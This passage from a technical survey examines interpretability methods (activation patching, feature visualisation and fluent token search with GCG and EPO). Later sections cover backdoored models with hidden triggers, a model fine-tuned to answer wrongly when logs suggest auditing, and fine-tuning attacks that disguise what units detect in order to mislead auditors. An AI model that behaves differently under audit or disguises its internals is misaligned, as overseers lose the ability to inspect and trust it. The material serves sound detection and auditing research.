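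Movement at right angles to (0, 2, 1), such as along (1, 0, 0) or (0, −1, 2), does not change the network's output. The faithful direction therefore has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched along the remainder, the output was 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, even the faithful direction, which carries x through the network, would count as illusory.

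The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its original length of about 0.45. In the GPT-2 experiments, each part was rescaled to length 1, which here gives an output of 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the failure worse, but in this calculation it makes the failure less severe.

The test fails to pick out the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. The remainder of the illusory direction points the same way as the remainder of the faithful one, so both give 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the illusory direction's remainder gives 2.6, which is better than the faithful direction's 1.8. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one, but this example shows that a large disconnected part is not enough to make a direction illusory.

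The reply also gives a general reason to expect disconnected parts. The activations that inputs can produce in the tiny network form a line through (1, 0, 1). Nothing in the network's design requires this line to be perpendicular to the directions that don't affect the output, and the same is true of larger networks. So a direction that follows a concept's natural variation will usually have some disconnected part. Wu and colleagues agree that the effect will be common in MLP layers, but they call it "a simple fact about the geometry of representations".

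They also argue that the GPT-2 experiment leaves nothing to explain because it failed to find any relevant structure. Its interchange accuracy was 4.2%, although GPT-2 completes about 91% of these sentences correctly. Their own run gave about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They add that log-odds can exaggerate small effects. For example, lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the log-odds by about 50% but doesn't change the answer.

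The shift in GPT-2 was larger. The log-odds started at about 3.5 on average, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. A 46.7% shift would reduce the odds to roughly 6.5 to 1, so the model would still give the same answer, but with much less confidence. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three shifts of this size would change it.

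The two sides therefore agree more about this MLP than it seems from their wording. One side says the patch failed, and the other says it worked through a pathway that is normally inactive. Under either reading, the patch does not show that the MLP normally carries the name signal.

The factual recall experiment is easier to criticise because, as Wu and colleagues note, each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. The direction might only make the model produce one particular answer. In the conference version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Geiger, who led the original work on DAS, co-authored both that version and Wu and colleagues' reply.

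### The choice of axes

Makelov and colleagues concede that in the tiny network the distinction between faithful and illusory directions is artificial. We can describe the same three-dimensional activation with a different set of perpendicular axes:

- (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries x to the output.
- (−1, 1, −2)/√6 varies with x but does not affect the output.
- (−1, 1, 1)/√3 is always 0 but could affect the output.

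With these axes, the illusory direction is the faithful one, and of the other two directions, one is disconnected and one is dormant. The network computes the same function with either set of axes, so we can't use its behaviour to choose between the two descriptions.

Similarly, the MLP in GPT-2 could be described either as inactive or as containing two signals about name order that normally cancel out. In the second case, a patch along one direction would change one signal without changing the other. This description is consistent with the finding that replacing the whole MLP has little effect.

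Makelov and colleagues consider this explanation less likely. They found an illusory direction even with random MLP weights, and they doubt that strong signals often cancel almost exactly. The geometric argument also predicts such a direction in every MLP layer between the relevant components. It would be surprising if all those layers were involved, because earlier studies found that most MLP layers play no significant role in a given task.

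Their argument also assumes that attention heads and MLP layers are meaningful units. Choosing new axes within the tiny network's one hidden layer is harmless, but making the MLP direction look faithful in GPT-2 would require axes that combine the MLP activation with the residual stream. They think such axes would give a less natural explanation, because heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work. This preference is reasonable but comes from experience with transformers rather than the mathematics of patching.

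### Patched activations outside the natural distribution

Grant and colleagues found that three interventions moved activations away from the natural distribution: patching with a difference of class means, reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS.

Patching can easily produce an activation outside the natural set. Suppose that the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues proved that some swaps of this kind produce points outside the natural set unless that set is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

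Patching can move an activation outside its natural distribution without causing harm. If the activation changes only along directions that the next layer discards, that layer's output stays the same. The change is more serious if it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

They constructed a small example with three units, each of which is active only when its input is positive. The network answers "class A" if any unit is active. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural class B inputs activate none. Adding the difference between the class means to one of the class B activations changes the answer to "class A", but only by activating the third unit, which no natural input activates. The experiment would seem to confirm that the mean difference represents the class, even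 though the network does not normally reach its answer this way.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that a test misses. In an extension of the example, the same patch gives the expected answer in some contexts but a third class in others. Testing every context is infeasible in a real model, so a patch that looks safe in an experiment may still change the model's behaviour in untested contexts.

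To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the DAS objective based on the distance between the patched activation and the average natural activation with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training with only this kind of penalty reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes outside the training data. The researchers caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller.

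These results show that common interventions often produce unnatural activations, but not that every such intervention is misleading. In the tiny network, patching the illusory direction gives (3, 2, 1), which is about 2.4 units from the nearest activation that an input can produce. Patching the faithful direction gives (1, 0, 5), which is farther away, at about 2.8 units. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from the patch.

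### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 experiment, patching the learned residual-stream direction shifted the log-odds by 140.7%, while patching the whole residual stream shifted them by 123.6%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explained how patching part of an activation can have more effect than patching all of it.

Let Δ = h_A − h_B be the full difference between two activations, and let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, patching along a direction v of length 1 changes the output by

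(g·v)(v·Δ).

Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to g·Δ, the effect of replacing the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than replacing the whole activation only if the other directions have a negative total effect, so that copying them too would push the output back. A larger effect doesn't mean that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

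The largest effect that any single direction can have is

½(g·Δ + |g||Δ|),

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between g and Δ. In the tiny network, Δ = (4, 0, 4) and g = (0, 2, 1). Replacing the whole activation raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. The best single direction raises it by about 8.3, to 9.3, although the input that supplied the patch was only 5. The result is exact here because the network is linear.

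The illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe is the case where g, the gradient of the output, is at right angles to Δ, the difference between the two activations. Replacing the whole activation then has no effect to first order, because the activations differ only along a direction that does not affect the output. But patching only along the direction halfway between g and Δ still changes the output by ½|g||Δ|.

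Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that the usual DAS objective favours such directions. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the answer becomes more confident, even after the effect has exceeded that of patching the whole activation. To test this, they trained DAS with different objectives on 90 tasks and 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

They began with the last activation before the output, where replacing the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. When they learned a direction using a cross-entropy loss, patching it had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3 times as large, depending on the model. They then started from the same initial directions but used a squared error that rewarded matching the effect of replacing the whole activation.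 The resulting effects differed from that target by a median of 3%.

Results were similar in earlier layers. In the six smallest models, patching the direction learned by cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, where a site is one layer at one part of the sentence. At 4,300 sites, patching a learned direction changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. These effects were mostly small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the input.

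Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz used squared error to match the effect of patching the whole activation at each site. The excess remained when they used the same loss to match the larger effect of changing the whole input. Because the type of loss was the same in both cases, the comparison is good evidence that the training target produces most of the excess.

Patching a learned direction can make later positions attend more to the patched position, even where replacing the whole activation would not. When the researchers held the attention weights fixed at their values from the unpatched run, 58% of the total excess disappeared. This helps explain why the simple formula was much less accurate inside the network than at the last activation. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction had a larger effect than the maximum the formula predicted.

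The experiments show that a large effect from patching a learned direction is not, by itself, strong evidence that the network normally uses that direction, but they do not provide a way to recognise the right one. Optimising a direction for a particular effect will tend to find one that produces it, if one exists, whatever that direction represents. In the tiny network, patching either the faithful or the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation. In GPT-2, patching the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, even though Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that the model uses something close to that direction. The direction's cosine similarity with the one to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

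In their new work, Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open the dispute over whether an effect that the whole activation does not produce is an illusion or evidence of hidden causal structure, treating it as a matter of interpretation. Their contribution is to measure how much of the effect the whole activation does not produce.

The large effect of a successful patch along a truth direction is less likely to come from the search for that direction when the direction is a difference of means than when DAS learned it. A difference of means is computed without using the network's output, so the fitting does not favor directions with a large effect. If every pair of inputs changes the activation along the same line, patching along the difference of means has the same effect as replacing the whole activation, to first order. The two effects were also close on most tasks in the experiments inside the network.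 Patching along a difference of means can still activate a hidden pathway, as the example with three units shows.

### Patched activations and searched inputs

A dormant direction is like the irrelevant property j in the earlier example about truth and belief. Searching for disagreement between probes rewards movement along j, just as DAS rewards movement along a dormant direction.

The comparison is limited because a patched activation may be one that no input can produce. The tiny network can only produce activations of the form (x, 0, x), so a search over inputs would never find one that gives (3, 2, 1).

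An input found by search always produces a reachable activation, so we cannot dismiss a split between two probes as the result of an unreachable state. A direction that is dormant on ordinary text might vary on a strange string of tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether inputs, as well as interventions, can activate the hidden routes in their experiments. But a reachable activation can have a large component along j, so the split may still be an artefact.

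## How feature visualisations can show what a unit never does on natural inputs

In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the method behind feature visualisation, which searches for inputs that excite a chosen unit (a neuron or one channel of an image network). The search produces a synthetic image, which people read as a picture of what the unit represents. The unit's activation is reachable, because an actual input produces it, but the image can still mislead. The unit may respond to it for reasons that play no part in its response to photographs.

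### Climbing from noise

The optimiser usually starts from an image x of random noise and repeats the step

x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x,

where f(x) is the unit's activation and η is the step size. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation fastest. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes, this generally finds a local maximum rather than the highest activation possible. To visualise a direction v instead of a unit, the researcher sets f(x) = v·h(x), where h(x) is the activation at the chosen layer. Text needs a different kind of search, because a token cannot change by a small amount.

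Plain gradient ascent rarely gives a readable picture. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applied it to the directions of linear probes for visual concepts such as "cat" and "boat", and the results often contained fine, high-frequency patterns like those in adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. Researchers therefore add constraints. *SALVE* (2025), for example, penalises large pixel values and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly transforms the image at each step so that the pattern can't depend on exact pixel positions. With similar constraints, the pictures in *Probing the Probes* were consistent with the natural images that best matched each concept.

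The constraints remove some unnatural patterns, but the resulting images still differ from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, trained a small classifier to tell photographs from visualisations of the image network Inception-V1, including unfinished ones from many stages of the optimisation. It correctly classified 99.49% of held-out images, even though the held-out visualisations came from units absent from its training data. In another network, ResNet-50, visualisations usually activated units far more strongly than any photograph did.

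### Two networks built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues used these differences to build networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how their units respond to photographs. Their fooling circuit has six units. Unit F responds to feathers, unit D responds to doughnuts, and unit E is the classifier, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation. The other three units compute

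B = max(0, D − kE),

C = max(0, F + kE − k),

A = B + C,

where k is a constant larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. For a visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Suppose that k is 100. A photograph with F = 30 and D = 1 gives A = 30, while a synthetic image with F = 2 and D = 40 gives A = 40. Someone who visualises A will therefore see a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in photographs.

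Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, so that each unit showed another unit's visualisation. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, a drop they attribute to the classifier's occasional mistakes. They could also make a unit's visualisation resemble the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that contained a copy of the painting.

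Their other method needs no classifier. It adds a silent unit, which stays at zero on natural images, to an existing unit with output y. The new output is

y + max(0, w′·x + b),

where x is now the input to the layer and w′ combines the original unit's weights with a strong component at right angles to them. The researchers made b negative enough to keep the added term at zero on photographs. During visualisation, the optimiser pushes the activation past the highest value that photographs reach, the silent unit switches on, and its weights determine the rest of the picture.

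With silent units, all 512 units in one ResNet-50 layer had almost the same visualisation, but top-1 and top-5 accuracy did not change. The altered network also gave the same prediction as the original for each of 5,878 photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. Testing on more photographs, even of unfamiliar objects, would therefore not have exposed the change.

A silent unit plays the same role as the dormant direction in the patching experiments, except that some input can activate it. The illusion can therefore occur even when a search is restricted to activations that inputs can produce.

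### The path test on ordinary networks

Visualisations can mislead in deliberately altered networks. To test whether they also mislead in an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that visualisations and photographs produce at each layer. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit shows why the unit responds to cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do.

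The path test uses Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two images rank the units in a layer. Let r_same be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, r_diff the average for photographs of different classes, and r_vis the average for a visualisation and a photograph of its class. The normalised similarity is

(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

A value of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and a value of 0 means it resembles them no more closely than photographs of an unrelated class do.

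The researchers ran the test on an unaltered Inception-V1, using the standard visualisation method from Chris Olah and colleagues (2017). They chose the last layer because each unit there has a known class. A full comparison across the network's 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they sampled ten classes and made ten visualisations for each.

The normalised similarity was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, a cat visualisation was no closer to photographs of cats than photographs of pizza or aeroplanes were. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They would accept differences in the earliest layers, which respond to simple features such as edges, but not in the later layers that supposedly respond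 to parts of objects.

The rise in similarity near the end is weak evidence of shared processing. The optimiser directly raises the activation of a unit in the last layer, so we would expect the activations to become more similar there even if they arose in different ways.

An unfamiliar image style alone might lower the similarity. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of ImageNet, and from NINCO, which contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets were still much more similar to one another than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore does not explain the result, although visualisations may differ from ImageNet much more than NINCO does.

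A weakness of the test is that it counts every unit in a layer equally, including those with no influence on the unit under study. For example, photographs of aeroplanes often share a blue sky, and a visualisation without one would score lower even if the unit ignored the sky. A low score shows that the activation as a whole is unusual, but not which parts of it drive the unit. A high score doesn't prove that the visualisation explains the unit well either. If a unit responds to grass and its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass, it could score high while misleading people about what the unit detects.

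Synthetic images do not always produce unusual responses. *CoSy* (2024) compared photographs of 50 classes with generated images of the same classes that had not been optimised to activate any unit. Both kinds of image activated the relevant class units about equally, though the generated images had a slightly higher median. This suggests that unusual responses come more from optimising an image for one unit than from the image being synthetic, but the comparison covered only the output units.

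### Repaired methods and newer models

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reran the path test with a different measure of correlation, and conventional visualisations again did poorly. The paper's own method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

f(x) − λ|h(x) − h(x₀)|,

where h is the activation at an earlier layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms use randomly transformed versions of the images. The resulting images were, on average, even more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. Without the penalty, the activations moved back towards those of conventional visualisations. Part of the improvement is built in, since the penalty directly rewards similar activations in one layer.

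A visualisation could mislead even when the network processed it much like a natural image. The researchers started from a photograph of an iguana that strongly inhibited the "school bus" unit. Maximising that unit changed the image substantially, and someone who saw only the result might think the network had found something like a bus in the photograph. The researchers therefore recommend also showing which regions of the original image affected the unit.

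One experiment tested whether accentuated images helped people predict which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, only slightly more than the 55.9% with the natural images that most activated the unit. With no explanation, they were right 50.3% of the time.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with a comparison to real images. The method records how strongly each channel responds across the positions in a set of reference images, then adjusts a synthetic image until its channels have similar distributions of activations. If a wheel normally excites a channel in two places, for instance, filling the image with wheels no longer improves the score. For units inside the network, the method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit, which addresses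 the problem of irrelevant backgrounds.

They compared it with older methods on five networks trained on ImageNet. In the table, "same network" is the share of visualisations that the network itself assigned to the intended class, and "CLIP" is the share that a separate image-and-text model classified correctly. The older method is the standard one from 2017.

| Network | Older method, same network | VITAL, same network | Older method, CLIP | VITAL, CLIP | Photographs, CLIP |
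|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3% | 99.9% | 6.7% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5% | 99.9% | 4.9% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1% | 100.0% | 2.8% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | 99.8% | 1.7% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% | 89.6% | 10.3% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

The older method's problems extend beyond Inception-V1 to newer designs, including the two vision transformers (ViT). Four of the five networks assigned most of its images to a class other than the one whose unit the optimiser was maximising. Görgün and colleagues also plotted the last hidden layer's activations for five dog breeds in two dimensions. The older visualisations collapsed to a single point away from all the photographs, while those from VITAL fell near the centre of the correct breed's cluster.

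These results show that the new images are recognisable and closer to natural ones. They are weaker evidence that the images reveal what a unit responds to, because much of the content comes from the reference photographs. The references for a class unit are photographs of that class, while those for an internal unit are the image patches most relevant to it in the available data. The picture of an internal unit may therefore depend on the dataset, as with neuron 221, whose top sentences had a different theme in each corpus.

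*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives a reason not to require feature visualisations to look realistic. If a network relies on a spurious feature, a picture that reveals it may need to look unlike any natural image, so a method that keeps its images close to photographs may not show that reliance.

### What the highest activation leaves undetermined

Better optimisation cannot fully solve the problem, because we can infer little about a function's other values from its maximum. Geirhos and colleagues used this observation to prove an impossibility theorem. They treated a unit as a function f from images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to activations between 0 and 1. They gave the observer perfect visualisations, which consist of the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, f_max and f_min.

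Without further information, the observer can guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, and be wrong by at most half the range on any image. By the theorem, no rule for interpreting visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any such rule, there is another function with the same visualisations for which the rule's prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This holds even if the observer knows that f is a neural network and that training has made it the best possible predictor for some data distribution.

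A related theorem covers the easier question of whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The table shows when visualisations guarantee a reliable answer.

| What the observer knows about f | Approximate activation on a new image | Closer to maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
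| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low enough |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The linear case is easy to check. Suppose that an image has two pixels, p and q, and consider the functions

f₁ = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − q) and f₂ = 0.1p + 0.9(1 − q).

f₁ and f₂ both have a maximum of 1 at p = 1, q = 0 and a minimum of 0 at p = 0, q = 1, so their visualisations are identical. But when both pixels are 1, f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1. Rival probes can likewise match on the available data and give opposite results on other inputs.

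This result depends on the limits on pixel values. Without them, and with a penalty on the input's length, the best input for a linear function would point along its weights and reveal them. A truth probe's score is linear in the activation but not in the text, so this exception does not help us interpret text found by search. Optimising the activation directly, with the same penalty, would only return the probe's direction, which we already know.

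The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but does not show that visualisations usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces the problematic functions. They also found preliminary evidence that visualisations are more useful when the first steps of the optimisation follow a straighter path. Across 84 units in Inception-V1, people tended to interpret a unit better when those steps turned less sharply, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between interpretability and the angle of the turns.

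### Changing a visualisation by fine-tuning

An auditor who inspects a network's architecture could notice a fooling circuit or an added silent unit. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this risk by changing only the existing weights.

Their method reshapes the unit's response along the optimiser's likely route. A "slingshot zone" covers the noisy images from which the optimiser is likely to start, a "landing zone" surrounds the target image, and a "tunnel" connects them. Inside the tunnel, the attacker trains the unit to have the gradient

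γ(x* − x),

where x* is the target image and γ is a positive constant. Each step of size η then multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − ηγ. If ηγ is 0.1, only about 0.5% of the distance remains after 50 steps. The training objective also penalises changes to the network's activations on natural images, which lie outside the tunnel.

The proof that the optimiser reaches the target assumes plain gradient ascent and exact control of the gradient. Bareeva and colleagues therefore also tested the attack on visualisation methods with random transformations. In ResNet-50, they tried to make the "wolf spider" unit show a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. They measured success by the visualisation's CLIP similarity to the target, its perceptual distance from the target, and how well it matched descriptions of the two subjects. They also checked whether the unit still distinguished photographs of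 wolf spiders from others.

Across 100 visualisations, the average CLIP similarity to the target rose from 0.53 to 0.69 and the perceptual distance fell from 0.69 to 0.59. The images also matched the description of a Dalmatian better and the description of a wolf spider worse. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, while the unit's AUROC for wolf spiders stayed at 1.00. The visualisations contained Dalmatian eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but did not reproduce the whole scene.

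A second experiment used a direction instead of a single unit. The researchers built a weapon detector on top of CLIP and trained it to classify assault rifles as harmless. They found the "assault rifle" direction by taking a difference of means, a method that can also produce a truth probe, and then manipulated the direction's visualisation to show a penguin. The visualisation's similarity to the target image rose from 0.60 to 0.88, while the direction's AUROC for assault rifles stayed at 1.00. Its AUROC for penguins rose from 0.50 to 0.62, so its behaviour on natural images did change somewhat.

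### Checking visualisations against natural images

To carry out these attacks, someone must be able to change the model, and the slingshot method also requires them to know something about where the optimiser will start. People who visualise a network they trained themselves have less reason to worry about such attacks. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the attack scenario may rarely be plausible. But nobody had tampered with the network in their path test, so limiting access to a model would not prevent the problem they found there.

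A better defence is to compare each visualisation with the natural images that most strongly activate the unit or direction. Bareeva and colleagues showed that this comparison can expose their own attack. Of the 100 test images that most strongly activated the "assault rifle" direction, about 91 were the same before and after the manipulation, and none showed a gentoo penguin, the species in the target image. For the "wolf spider" unit, about 72 were the same, and the only Dalmatian ranked first. An auditor looking at these images would see that the visualisation was misleading.

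In earlier experiments by Judy Borowski and colleagues, participants could use visualisations to identify the more strongly activating of two photographs more often than chance, but they did better with natural images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside other evidence. They also propose the path test as a routine check for new methods, and a later section covers how it might apply to truth probes.

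An attack can change a unit's top natural images as well as its visualisation. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) fine-tuned networks to change both, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But when Bareeva and colleagues tried this method on the "wolf spider" unit, it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 7 to 18 points, depending on the settings, and did not produce a convincing Dalmatian.

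## Searching for inputs that drive a probe

A search for text that drives a probe has to replace whole tokens, because it can't change a token slightly the way an image search can brighten a pixel. It therefore needs a way to propose promising replacements, and the model has to be run on each one to measure its effect on the probe.

### Proposing and scoring tokens

Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. A search could adjust these vectors smoothly, but the result would usually lie between real tokens, and rounding to the nearest token can lose most of the activation. Most methods use the gradient only as a guide. Let f be the quantity to maximise and g its gradient with respect to the embedding at one position. If e_a is the embedding of the current token and e_b that of a possible replacement, the estimated gain from the swap is

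g·(e_b − e_a).

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The estimate is often wrong because the step from one token to another is long, so the search runs the model on a sample of the highest-ranked swaps and keeps the one that works best. This method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), came from research on attacks against chat models.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how rough the estimate is for sparse autoencoder features in the model Gemma 2 2B. Among the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens, a better rank barely raised the chance that a swap would help, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top ranks. Candidates can also come from the language model's own next-word predictions, which need no gradient and tend to keep the text more natural.

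### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG usually produces gibberish, because nothing in its objective favours ordinary language. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a term for fluency so that people could read the results and learn what a part of the model responds to. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

f(x) − λC(x).

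Here x is a prompt, and f(x) can be a neuron's activation or the projection onto any direction. C(x) is the average cross-entropy per token, which is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity. λ sets how heavily improbable text is penalized.

The right price differs from one neuron to the next, so EPO uses eight values of λ at once, from 0.1 to 10. In the main experiments, it worked as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
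2. For each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist 512 replacement tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with a shortlisted one.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each value of λ, keep the copy with the highest objective.
5. Return to step 2, for 300 rounds in total. Every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts except one, which helps the search escape from dead ends.

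A run scores about 77,000 prompts, out of roughly 10^56 possible ones for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. It produces a trade-off curve, a set of prompts in which those with higher activation are less fluent. The table shows parts of the curves for two neurons in Pythia-12B. For comparison, the perplexity of an average 12-token passage from the Pile is about 40, and that of a passage two standard deviations less predictable is about 365.

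| Neuron | Prompt | Perplexity | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | STV is the best format on TV, the radio and | 30 | 0.13 |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 94 | 3.03 |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA | 7,854 | 3.62 |
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap | 82 | 2.59 |
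| Layer 2, neuron 0 | HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In | 549 | 4.71 |
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent | 156,520 | 6.71 |

Readable text produces most of the highest activation found in the search for the layer 17 neuron, but the layer 2 neuron's activation more than doubles once the search no longer favors fluent text.

### Searched prompts and natural examples

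Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron in layer 10 more closely, running EPO 60 times from different starting prompts. The neuron responds to phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example" and "i.e.", and to the Spanish "ejemplo". It also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and finding that in ordinary text would require searching a very large collection.

The strongest prompts often combined several of these phrases. One ended "(ie example, if" and was about as predictable as ordinary text, although people seldom write "i.e." and "example" side by side. At similar fluency, the prompts found by search produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the strongest examples in 500 million tokens of the Pile.

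The search is less informative about how the neuron behaves at ordinary activation levels. Nearly all the prompts with activations above 5 involved examples, but many unrelated prompts reached activations of up to 5. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest prompts can mislead when they don't represent a neuron's typical behaviour, and cite the BERT experiment. For another neuron, in layer 3, even the prompts with the highest activations had no clear theme.

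They also applied EPO to random directions, which are a closer parallel to the difference between two probes. They drew 50 random vectors at each of seven layers and compared the best searched prompts with the best passages in 100 million tokens of the Pile. With no limit on perplexity, the searched prompts produced higher activations. When they counted only searched prompts with an average cross-entropy below 6, the natural passages produced slightly higher activations.

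A search can therefore find inputs that drive a direction nobody chose for its meaning, so finding inputs that drive w_A − w_B would not show that this difference means anything. If the difference behaves like a random direction, a search restricted to fluent text might not find a larger gap between the probes than a scan of ordinary text would.

### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compares search methods on 715 tasks. In 205, the method has to write text that strongly activates a chosen sparse autoencoder feature. In another 500, it has to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that a language model predicts a different word later. The last ten use models that researchers fine-tuned to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt, and the method has to recover the trigger.

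EPO changes one token at a time, so it gets stuck when a better sentence needs several new words at once. Graham and colleagues tried two remedies. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to the chat model GPT-4o and adds GPT-4o's rewrites to the pool. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of the others, then has a second model, LLaDA, fill in the rest.

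The table gives results for 102 features in Gemma 2 2B. An activation of 1 equals the highest activation found in a large collection of natural text. The figures include only text with an average cross-entropy between 3 and 9, and the second column gives the number of features for which each method produced any such text.

| Method | Features with text in range | Average activation | Beat the natural examples |
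|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 3.79 | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO | 101 | 3.11 | 96% |
| GCG | 80 | 2.11 | 69% |
| GPT-4o alone | 75 | 0.45 | 17% |

All three versions of EPO went far beyond natural text, but the differences between them are less certain. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of features, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.5% to 69.6%.

The fluency standard is loose, since a cross-entropy of 9 means a perplexity of about 8,100. But cross-entropy does track how fluent sentences seem to people. When five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences, those with higher cross-entropy nearly always got lower average ratings (a rank correlation of −0.94).

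One feature's published description and natural examples misled GPT-4o about what it responds to, but prompts found by EPO showed that it responds mostly to the number "1".

In the story tasks, EPO often met the objective in an unintended way. One story ends with economists finding a politician's healthcare plan either "rash" or "sound", and the task was to make "rash" more likely. EPO wrote a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which pointed the model towards the skin-condition sense of "rash". In eight of 20 sampled stories, EPO inserted the target word itself.

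When searching for hidden triggers, EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts but never found a password of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues explain that a token-by-token search gets no reward until the whole password is in place. For the same reason, a search for inputs on which truth probes disagree could find disagreements caused by artefacts more easily than genuine ones, even if both exist. A common misconception may need several particular words before the probes disagree about it, whereas an irrelevant property such as odd punctuation can build up one token at a time.

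Graham and colleagues used EPO to search for the trigger in a model that had learned to answer science questions wrongly whenever a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. Maximising the probability of wrong answers never recovered the trigger. They then trained a linear probe on labelled examples with and without the trigger, and ran EPO on the probe's direction. The new prompts were much closer to real audit messages, and nearly 100% of them made the model answer wrongly.

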